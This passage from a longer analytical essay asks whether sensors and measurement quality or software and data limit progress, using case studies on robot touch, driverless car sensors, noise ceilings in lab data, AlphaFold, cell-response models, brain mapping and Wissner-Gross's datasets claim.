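Passing a fair teleoperation test doesn't show that a robot hand will last. A hand that does a task for ten minutes may break within weeks, and durability is where human-like hands do worst. Lee (2026), in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, quotes IEEE Spectrum's conclusion that such hands are either very fragile or very expensive, probably both, and for now are good only for research and demonstrations. This is a hardware limit of manufacturing and cost, which a teleoperation test can't detect.

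### Brooks's case for touch

The teleoperation test usually leaves out touch, since most operators feel little or nothing of what the robot touches. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that missing touch is the decisive gap. Companies such as Figure and Tesla planned to train humanoids on videos of people using their hands, but he thinks video lacks the information that dexterity depends on.

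His evidence begins with the human hand. Its hairless skin contains about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Different kinds respond to light pressure, stretching skin and the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

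Brooks also argues that robots have no touch data equivalent to the recordings that speech recognition, image labelling and language models learned from. People had spent a century or more perfecting those recordings so that others could listen, look or read far away. The recordings therefore kept what a human needs. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch and play it back.

The match video is a good experiment because it removes one sensor, fingertip touch, and keeps the same brain and hand. The woman still lit the match, in 28 seconds. Relative to her normal speed, she was no slower than many current robots, which Rivière and Denain put at 3 to 10 times slower than people. So fingertip touch made her faster and more reliable, but she could do the task without it. The video doesn't show that vision alone is enough, though, because she could still feel forces in her muscles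 and in the rest of her fingers.

Robots that rely on cameras soon provided more direct evidence. Brooks had pointed to fifteen challenge tasks, proposed by his colleague Benjie Holson, that an eight-year-old can do. Three months later, Physical Intelligence reported that its robot had done the hardest task in three of the five categories and the middle one in the other two, mostly after less than nine hours of data collection per task. The robot unlocked a door with a key, which Holson had called extremely difficult without force sensing. The hardest tasks in the other two categories were physically impossible for its grippers, though a metal tool would have made one of them possible.

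This refutes the strong claim that cameras can't support fine manipulation. It is weaker evidence against what Brooks says about dexterity in general, because the robot succeeded only about half the time and Rivière and Denain found no demonstration that it could open other locks. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, and nothing so far has proved him wrong. Holson told Scientific American that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He named reliability and safety as the biggest bottleneck.

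*Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, a reply to Brooks, accepts part of his argument but for a different reason. Current robot models remember very little and choose each movement mainly from the latest image. When a gripper closes around an unfamiliar object, that image may lack information the model needs, which touch can supply. If so, a model with a better memory might need less touch, and what looks like a missing sensor would partly be a weakness in control.

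### The same robot with and without touch

The World Economic Forum's *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation* (2026) points out that robotics has no shared measure of dexterity, so results from different laboratories are hard to compare. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments that test the same robot with and without a sense of touch.

*Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) did this for both touch and the small cameras on a robot's wrists, while leaving its other cameras on. When the robot had to pick up an eraser and wipe a whiteboard, it succeeded in these shares of 60 trials:

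| | Without touch | With touch |
|---|---|---|
| Without wrist cameras | 22% | 72% |
| With wrist cameras | 47% | 65% |

Touch added 50 percentage points without the wrist cameras but only 18 with them, so the two sensors provide some of the same information. The drop from 72 to 65 per cent is four trials and may be chance. The robot took an object out of an opaque bag in 82 per cent of trials with touch but no wrist cameras, and in 50 per cent with wrist cameras but no touch. No camera outside the bag can see the object, so this is a clear sensor limit. For inserting a plug, the corresponding rates were 47 and 33 per cent, a difference too small to rule out chance.

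Transparent objects cause similar trouble. In *Visible Touch* (2026), a robot with touch sensing tried again after it missed its grasp on a clear tube. Without touch sensing, it apparently couldn't tell that its gripper was empty, and it didn't retry before the trial ended. On the other tasks, it retried with or without touch sensing.

But adding touch sensors often doesn't improve a robot's performance. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) tested two programs that use touch against the vision-only programs they were based on, and found no meaningful improvement in success, force or speed. One reason was the hardware, because the sensor covered only the inside of the fingertip, and the back of the finger hit the object when the robot screwed a nut onto a thread. Another reason was control. The people who gave the demonstrations had felt around for the right position, but the programs did not, even though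 they received touch signals that might have helped.

How a robot's control program uses touch can matter as much as whether it has touch data at all. *SimpleTouch* (2026) reports an average success rate of 77.5 per cent for its program, compared with 45.2 per cent for the best comparable one, with the same 50 demonstrations per task. Both programs had touch data, so the presence of a touch sensor can't explain the 32-point difference.

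Touch may also be more important for learning a skill than for carrying it out. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), simulated robots had touch during training and only cameras afterwards. They inserted a tube in 92 per cent of trials and lifted a bottle in 96 per cent, but put a bottle in place in only 37 per cent. This supports Brooks on training data but counts against him on hardware, at least for some tasks. The tube skill was fragile, however, and altering the camera conditions cut its success rate to 58 per cent.

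Whether hardware or control is the limit depends on the task. For tidying a room or slotting in a battery, the robot's body and cameras are good enough, and control is the limit. A camera-only robot lacks a sensor it needs for finding things in a bag or noticing a missed grasp on clear plastic. Opening a sealed bottle takes stronger motors, and putting a nut on a screw seems to take both wider sensor coverage and software that can guide the motion by touch.

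### Three races for driverless cars

With cars, nobody had to ask whether the body was good enough, because people already drove ordinary vehicles over the same ground. Only the sensors and the software were in doubt. DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested both in three races:

| Race | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | 7.4 miles |
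| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | 6 hours 54 minutes |
| 2007 | About 60 miles of streets with traffic | 11 | 6 | 4 hours 10 minutes |

The vehicle that got 7.4 miles in 2004 was Sandstorm, a converted military truck from Carnegie Mellon University. In 2005 it finished the whole course, 11 minutes behind the winner. Much the same truck, with the same general kind of laser scanner, went 18 times as far, which suggests software was the main limit in 2004. This isn't a perfect swap test, because the team had also worked on the sensors and mechanics in between.

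The 2005 winner, Stanford's Stanley, shows what kind of software was missing. Its five industrial laser scanners each measured distances along a single line across the ground ahead, and its program assembled the lines into a map as the car moved. A slight error in the car's estimated tilt could make flat ground look like an obstacle, and a simple version of the program wrongly flagged about an eighth of the drivable ground. The team then had a person drive the car and tuned the program by treating everything the car rolled over as safe, which cut false alarms to well below 1 per cent. Stanley also learned from the lasers what the nearby road looked like and searched for the same colours in its camera image. This extended its view of the road from roughly 25 metres to 70, so it could safely go faster.

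By 2007 the sensors had changed too. David Hall, an engineer who had entered the earlier races, was selling a spinning unit with 64 lasers that measured about a million distances a second in every direction. Stanley's five scanners together had measured about 68,000 a second, all in front of the car. Five of the six finishers in 2007 used Hall's sensor. Virginia Tech's car came third without it, so the sensor was a great help but not necessary.

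The software also had to do much more in 2007, such as tracking other cars and giving way at junctions, and richer measurements didn't guarantee that it would succeed. The car from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had Hall's sensor, a dozen simpler laser scanners and 15 radars, but it still collided with Cornell's car at low speed. The two teams analysed the collision together and found errors in both cars' software. MIT's software had mistaken the slow-moving Cornell car for a group of stationary objects.

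### Cameras or lasers

Driverless car companies later disagreed about whether they needed laser sensors. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless car project, uses them on all its cars. Its sixth-generation design has 13 cameras, 4 laser sensors and 6 radars, down from 29 cameras and 5 laser sensors in the fifth. Tesla relies on cameras and stopped fitting radar in 2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive with their eyes and roads are built for vision, so cameras with good enough software must suffice.

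What lasers add is precise distance. Two cameras find distance from the small shift between their images, and the error grows with the square of the distance:

error = distance² × matching error ÷ (focal length × camera spacing)

For cameras 0.2 metres apart with a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, the error in estimated distance is about 6 cm at 10 metres and more than 6 metres at 100. A laser is typically accurate to a few centimetres at either range. But human eyes are closer together than those cameras, and people drive without knowing distances to the nearest metre. Musk's argument shows that eyes and a brain are enough for driving, but a car's cameras may cope worse than eyes with glare, darkness or dirt.

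Waymo has the stronger deployment record. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and by the company's own comparison they had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers on the same roads. That is still too few miles to compare deaths, since American roads have only about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and began to remove the employees only in January 2026. Waymo took a long time too. Holson told Scientific American that it was driving on public roads in 2009 but couldn't sell him a ride until 2024.

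Waymo's lead can't be attributed to lasers alone, because the companies differ in many other ways. Waymo makes detailed maps of each city beforehand and was years ahead in testing without a driver. A fair comparison, like those in the touch experiments, would train and test one company's software both with and without laser data. Neither company has published such a test on the road.

Crash records allow a version of the teleoperation test in the meantime. In October 2024 the American road safety regulator began investigating Tesla's driving software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Investigators could show people the camera footage from the seconds before each crash. If viewers spot the danger in time to brake, better software could have avoided the crash with the same cameras. If they can't, the car needed a better camera or another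 kind of sensor. Lasers would help most with glare and darkness, but fog and dust scatter laser light too, so radar would probably be more useful in those conditions.

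## How measurement quality limits AI trained on scientific data

The noise ceiling is the best score any model can get on a set of measurements. Researchers estimate it by measuring the same thing twice, and the more the two results disagree, the lower the ceiling. They need the repeat measurement because nobody can see how much a perfect model could predict just by looking at a gene sequencer's output, whereas people can judge a car's cameras by watching the footage.

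### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose each measured value is the true value plus a random error. An instrument's reliability is the share of the variation in its readings that comes from real differences:

reliability = variance of true values ÷ variance of measured values

Random errors are unrelated to a model's predictions, so on average they add nothing to the match between the two. But they do spread the measurements out, by a factor of 1/√reliability. A correlation is the match divided by the spread, so it shrinks by √reliability. When both quantities contain errors, both shrink it:

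observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A model's predictions contain no measurement error, so their reliability is 1. A perfect model's predictions have a correlation of 1 with the true values, so their correlation with the measured values is the square root of the measurements' reliability, which is the ceiling for any model.

For example, an assay (a laboratory test) might measure how strongly compounds block an enzyme, on a logarithmic scale. Repeated tests of one compound have a standard deviation of 0.3, about a factor of two in strength, and results across all the compounds have a standard deviation of 0.5. Error therefore accounts for 0.09 of the total variance of 0.25, or 36 per cent, which leaves a reliability of 0.64. The ceiling on a model's correlation with the measured results is the square root of the reliability, or 0.8. A model with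 a measured correlation of 0.72 therefore has a correlation of 0.72 ÷ 0.8, or 0.9, with the true values.

| Assay | Reliability | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Average of four tests per compound | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| One test each, more varied compounds (standard deviation 1.0) | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| One test each, very similar compounds (standard deviation 0.35) | 0.27 | 0.52 |

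Testing each compound four times halves the error, as would using an instrument twice as precise. The last two rows use the same instrument, but a score of 0.5 would be nearly perfect on the similar compounds and poor on the varied ones, so the ceiling depends on the data set as well as the instrument. *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise* (2019) derives the corresponding limit for R², the share of variation a model explains. This limit is 1 minus the ratio of error variance to measured variance, or 0.64 for the original assay.

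Random errors in training data average out over many examples, so they do less damage than errors that repeat. A model can therefore be more accurate than the individual measurements it learned from, though noisy test data will hide this. A badly calibrated instrument repeats the same error, which makes its measurements look more reliable and trains the model to reproduce the error.

### Checking a model against repeated measurements

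The correlation between two independent sets of measurements equals the reliability of one set. In the assay above, it would be 0.64, well below the 0.8 ceiling for a perfect model, because the second set of measurements has its own errors.

People sometimes mistake the correlation between repeated measurements for the highest score a model can reach. *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction* (2026) predicts which cancer cells respond most to a drug. Its best method scores 0.701, which is 93 per cent of the ceiling it reports, the agreement of about 0.754 between repeated measurements. If 0.754 is an ordinary correlation between single measurements, the ceiling is instead √0.754, or about 0.87, and the method reaches 81 per cent of it.

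When the final data average all the repeats, researchers also correct the noise ceiling for that averaging. To compute the standard estimate analysed in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), they split the repeats into halves, correlate the halves to get ρ, and take √(2ρ/(1+ρ)) as the ceiling. Halves that correlate at 0.64 give a ceiling of 0.88.

A model that scores below the ceiling set by measurement noise may need more data or a better method. *RECOVER* (2022), which predicts pairs of drugs that work unusually well together, reached a correlation of 0.47, and the paper estimated a maximum of 0.64. Noise lowers the maximum from 1 to 0.64, but something else caused the remaining gap.

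Training on progressively larger samples can show what. *SC3* (2026) did this for models that predict how well chemicals dissolve, and fitted this curve:

error = a × N^(−b) + c

After 28,000 to 217,000 training examples, most of the models came within 5 per cent of the error they would each have with unlimited data. That remaining error was still well above the noise in repeated laboratory measurements. More data of the same kind or a more precise instrument would barely have helped. *SC3* attributes the remaining error to the way the models represent molecules.

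### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Experimenters have found most known shapes by crystallising the protein and inferring its shape from how the crystal scatters X-rays. Since 1971 they have deposited the results in the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold 2 trained on about 132,000 of these structures. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) describes them as the product of decades of painstaking and expensive work.

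Measurement alone doesn't explain AlphaFold 2's success, because the first AlphaFold had nearly the same database. In CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that experimenters have not yet published, the median score on the hardest proteins rose from just under 60 out of 100 for AlphaFold in 2018 to 87 for AlphaFold 2 in 2020, while the Protein Data Bank grew by less than a fifth. AlphaFold 2's median over all proteins was 92. CASP's organisers informally regard about 90 as comparable with experiment, so there was little measurable error left to remove.

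The first AlphaFold predicted distances between parts of the protein, and a separate program then searched for a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 uses a very different method and produces the shape directly. According to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*, the designers of AlphaFold 2 also built in the rule that rotating a protein doesn't change its structure, so the network didn't have to learn this from examples.

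Ahdritz and colleagues rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as OpenFold and retrained it on parts of the database. They scored it by the share of distances between atoms that matched the measured structure within set tolerances:

| Model | Training structures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First AlphaFold, 2018 | Over 100,000 | 0.62 |
| OpenFold | 1,000 chosen at random | 0.64 |
| OpenFold | 10,000 chosen at random | Over 0.81 |
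| OpenFold | All 132,000 | 0.83 |
| OpenFold | About 2,000, from 5% of fold types | 0.57 |
| OpenFold | About 6,400, from 10% of fold types | 0.68 |
| OpenFold | 15,400, mostly spirals (α-helices) | 0.69 |

In this swap test on the training data, the new method did about as well with a hundredth of the structures as the first AlphaFold did with all of them. The comparison isn't exact, because the first AlphaFold's 2018 score comes from different proteins, but it makes it very unlikely that a shortage of structures held the first AlphaFold back. Variety mattered more than quantity, since training on 1,000 random structures gave a better model than training on 2,000 from a few fold types.

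Ahdritz and colleagues cut only the number of structures used to train OpenFold, so their experiments don't show that AlphaFold needed little data overall. For each protein, OpenFold also received an alignment of related sequences from other species, which helps because parts of a protein that touch tend to mutate together. Every run still drew on the full sequence databases. Gene sequencers produced that data, and cheap sequencing may have mattered more than the tools used to measure structures. DeepMind also designed and tested AlphaFold 2 with the whole structure database, and nobody knows whether it could have found the design with 1,000 structures.

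The Protein Data Bank held 1,000 structures by about 1993 and 10,000 by about 1999, though they were less varied than a random sample of today's structures. Computing power would then have been a serious obstacle to training a model like OpenFold, which reached about 90 per cent of its final accuracy in 1,500 GPU-hours. If each GPU sustained 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, that training took 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would have taken the fastest supercomputer of 2000 21 months at full speed.

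Later work has weakened the case for AlphaFold 2's specialised design, but hasn't added evidence that more structures are needed. *SimpleFold* (2025) trained a general-purpose network with 700 million parameters on the Protein Data Bank alone and got reasonable results, though adding earlier models' predictions to the training data improved them.

When measurements limit AlphaFold, it is because they are incomplete. Some proteins switch between two quite different folds, but a crystal usually captures only one. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports that AlphaFold found the second fold for 35 per cent of 92 such proteins, even though that fold was in its training data and researchers had sampled about 300,000 structures. When the second fold was not in the training data, AlphaFold found it for one of seven proteins.

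### Predicting how cells respond

Models of living cells have had no such success. In a Perturb-seq experiment, biologists turn individual genes down or up in thousands of cells, then sequence each cell's RNA to see which other genes became more or less active. A model that predicted the results could save much of this work.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep learning models. Five were foundation models, pretrained on large collections of cells. For pairs of genes, the main comparison was a sum:

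predicted activity = activity with A changed + activity with B changed − activity in untreated cells

All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum on 62 pairs they hadn't seen. For single genes they hadn't seen, none of the models tested consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average response to all the other changes.

One explanation is that the scoring was unfair. The usual score is the correlation between predicted and measured changes from untreated cells. Treated cells may all differ from untreated ones in the same way, whichever gene the biologists altered. If this common shift makes up 64 per cent of the variation, predicting it alone gives a correlation of √0.64, or 0.8, without any information about the altered gene. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the effect in simulations and two real datasets. It proposed comparing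 each response with the average treated cell and giving more weight to genes that really change, which removes the average prediction's advantage. A later paper, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, attributes the negative results largely to poor metrics.

That criticism is sound, and Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber covered the problem in slides for a workshop run by EMBL (2025), a European biology institute. But the criticism doesn't explain the result for pairs, because the sum gives a different prediction for each pair and also won on several other measures. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* argues that the debate shouldn't be about a single average score. In its tests on nine datasets, simple rules nearly solved about 40 per cent of the cases, so a deep model could show an advantage only on the rest.

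Artefacts also inflate scores on some metrics. Many models predict one average cell, which the scoring software copies many times to imitate an experiment. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) calculate that 100 copies make a predicted change look 7.6 times as strong statistically, although the copies add no information. After limiting this effect, they found that the best of eight methods was a random forest, a fairly simple technique that combines many decision trees. It used a catalogue of what biologists already know about each gene.

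Another explanation is noise. More than 90 per cent of the entries in this kind of data are typically zero, partly because the sequencer misses much of the RNA. Four of the datasets in Panagopoulos and colleagues' comparison have a median of 45 to 121 cells per altered gene. The Arc Institute measured a median of about 1,045 for its 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of cells, so it should be roughly three to five times smaller in the Arc Institute's data.

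Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all of the models did worse than the baseline on average error per gene. The institute thinks technical noise makes it hard to improve on that measure. The winning team added ordinary statistics to its neural network because "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines".

Researchers usually estimate the ceiling for these data by splitting the cells with a given altered gene into two random halves and comparing them. This can overestimate the ceiling. Biologists alter a small number of cells, which then multiply, so both halves contain close relatives that resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the gene. Xuanrui Huang (2026), in *Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens*, tested this on human T cells (a type of immune cell), with changes that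 should do nothing because they target genes the cells don't use. The random halves agreed in direction for 96 to 100 per cent of these changes, while halves that shared no relatives agreed for about 50 per cent, as expected by chance.

Measuring more cells made changes with no effect look more reliable. In one donor's cells, the correlation between random halves rose from 0.08 to 0.24 as the number of cells quadrupled. The usual correction turns 0.24 into a reliability of 0.39. Huang found much less of this false reliability in the standard laboratory cell lines that most benchmarks use.

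Noise can't fully explain the models' weak results. In the 2025 benchmark, a linear model that had learned from altered cells of another type consistently beat all the others on the same measurements, so the noise must allow at least that much accuracy. Pretraining on atlases of unaltered cells helped only a little, so the models probably lacked training data from the right kind of experiment.

The 2026 challenge supports the same conclusion. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict responses in six cell lines that they saw only in their normal state, and could train on any data, including their own. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that a laboratory at Illumina won with a score of 0.4399, and that all of the top seven teams used real experiments to find answers. Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas, but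 the company makes gene sequencers and so has an interest in saying that sequencing more cells is the solution. Because teams could use private experiments, the ranking also partly rewards the size of the laboratory.

### Scanning brains

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal workings as well as its outward behaviour. Imaging resolution sets a hard limit on this. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so following them takes voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of roughly 20 nanometres or less. A hospital brain scan has voxels about a millimetre wide, each containing tens of thousands of neurons, so no algorithm can recover the brain's wiring from such a scan.

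Electron microscopes can resolve the fine structure of the brain, but only in dead tissue cut into thin slices. A typical scan has pixels 4 nanometres wide in slices 40 nanometres thick. At one byte per voxel, a cubic millimetre takes 1.6 million gigabytes to store, and a whole mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take about 800 million. Halving the voxel size in every dimension multiplies the data by eight.

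Microscopes had enough resolution to map the wiring between neurons decades ago. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, after tracing it by hand in electron microscope images. Mapping has since become faster and cheaper. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, thanks to faster microscopes and AI that traces the fibres.

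In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Mapping it would have cost $2.3 billion at the worm's price per neuron, or $14 million at the zebrafish's price of $100 per neuron. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The whole brain has about 70 million neurons, so mapping it at $100 per neuron would cost $7 billion. People also still have to correct the AI's tracing, and this takes longer for the large, branching neurons of mammals.

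Electron microscopy also misses much of what a model needs. It shows which neurons connect, but very little about which chemical signals they use, which receptors detect those signals, or which ion channels (the pores that control a neuron's electrical behaviour) each cell has. These properties determine how strong a connection is and how easily a neuron fires. Wiring data has not been enough even for the worm, whose 302 neurons are easy to simulate. Its wiring has been public for forty years, and models of it still reproduce only specific behaviours.

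Recording living brains would fill some of the gap. Microscopes can now follow activity in almost the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and in about a million neurons of a mouse's cortex. But Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method had captured individual spikes (a neuron's electrical pulses) from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. It is also very rare to have both recordings and wiring from the same individual. In one exception, MICrONS, researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons before slicing the tissue.

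A better method can sometimes overcome an instrument's limits. Expansion microscopy, for example, swells tissue before imaging it. If a light microscope resolves 300 nanometres and the tissue swells 16-fold in each direction, the effective resolution is about 19 nanometres. The method also keeps molecular labels that electron microscopy loses, so it could provide both fine resolution and molecular information.

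At the start of 2026, researchers had complete maps of fly brains, scans of several zebrafish brains awaiting correction, and no complete map of any mammal's brain. A single GPU can run a simplified simulation of an insect's whole nervous system, so the main limit for insects is missing measurements. Simulating a mammal's brain would also strain computers, more in memory and the links between chips than in raw speed.

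### Do breakthroughs wait for datasets?

In 2016 the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross made a general claim about data in an essay for the website Edge. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* lists six famous advances and how long before each one its main algorithm and its main dataset had appeared:

| Advance | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
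| Deep Blue, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | Under 1 year |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet classifies images, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

The algorithms were 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that datasets might have been the limiting factor, and that producing good ones could speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

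The dates don't support that conclusion, because he dated algorithms by their earliest ancestor and datasets by their latest version. He counted Watson's text as one year old because it had been updated the year before, yet Wikipedia, one of its sources, dates from 2001. If he had dated GoogLeNet's method by its latest version, it would have been new in 2014 and younger than the images it was trained on. Chess players had also been writing down their games for centuries before anyone compiled Deep Blue's collection.

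His six cases are all successes, chosen from the most publicised advances, so they leave out datasets that sat unused because nobody had a good enough method, such as the worm's wiring diagram. The Protein Data Bank had 10,000 structures some 21 years before AlphaFold 2, which relies on attention, the core of the transformer design published only three years before AlphaFold 2. Researchers also tend to build a dataset when they think a problem is within reach, and they often announce success by a score on that same dataset, which partly explains the short gap.

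The table also omits hardware, although Deep Blue used special chips and LeCun's 1989 workstation could not have trained GoogLeNet in a reasonable time.

A weaker version of his claim, that data is often undervalued, holds up better. In experiments with small language models, Patel and Han attributed about two thirds of the gains in training efficiency to data. Wissner-Gross also predicted that the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might already be enough for machines to pass standardised exams within a few years, given the right training data. GPT-4 passed many such exams in 2023, but it used the transformer, which didn't exist in 2016, and far more computation than any training run had used by then.
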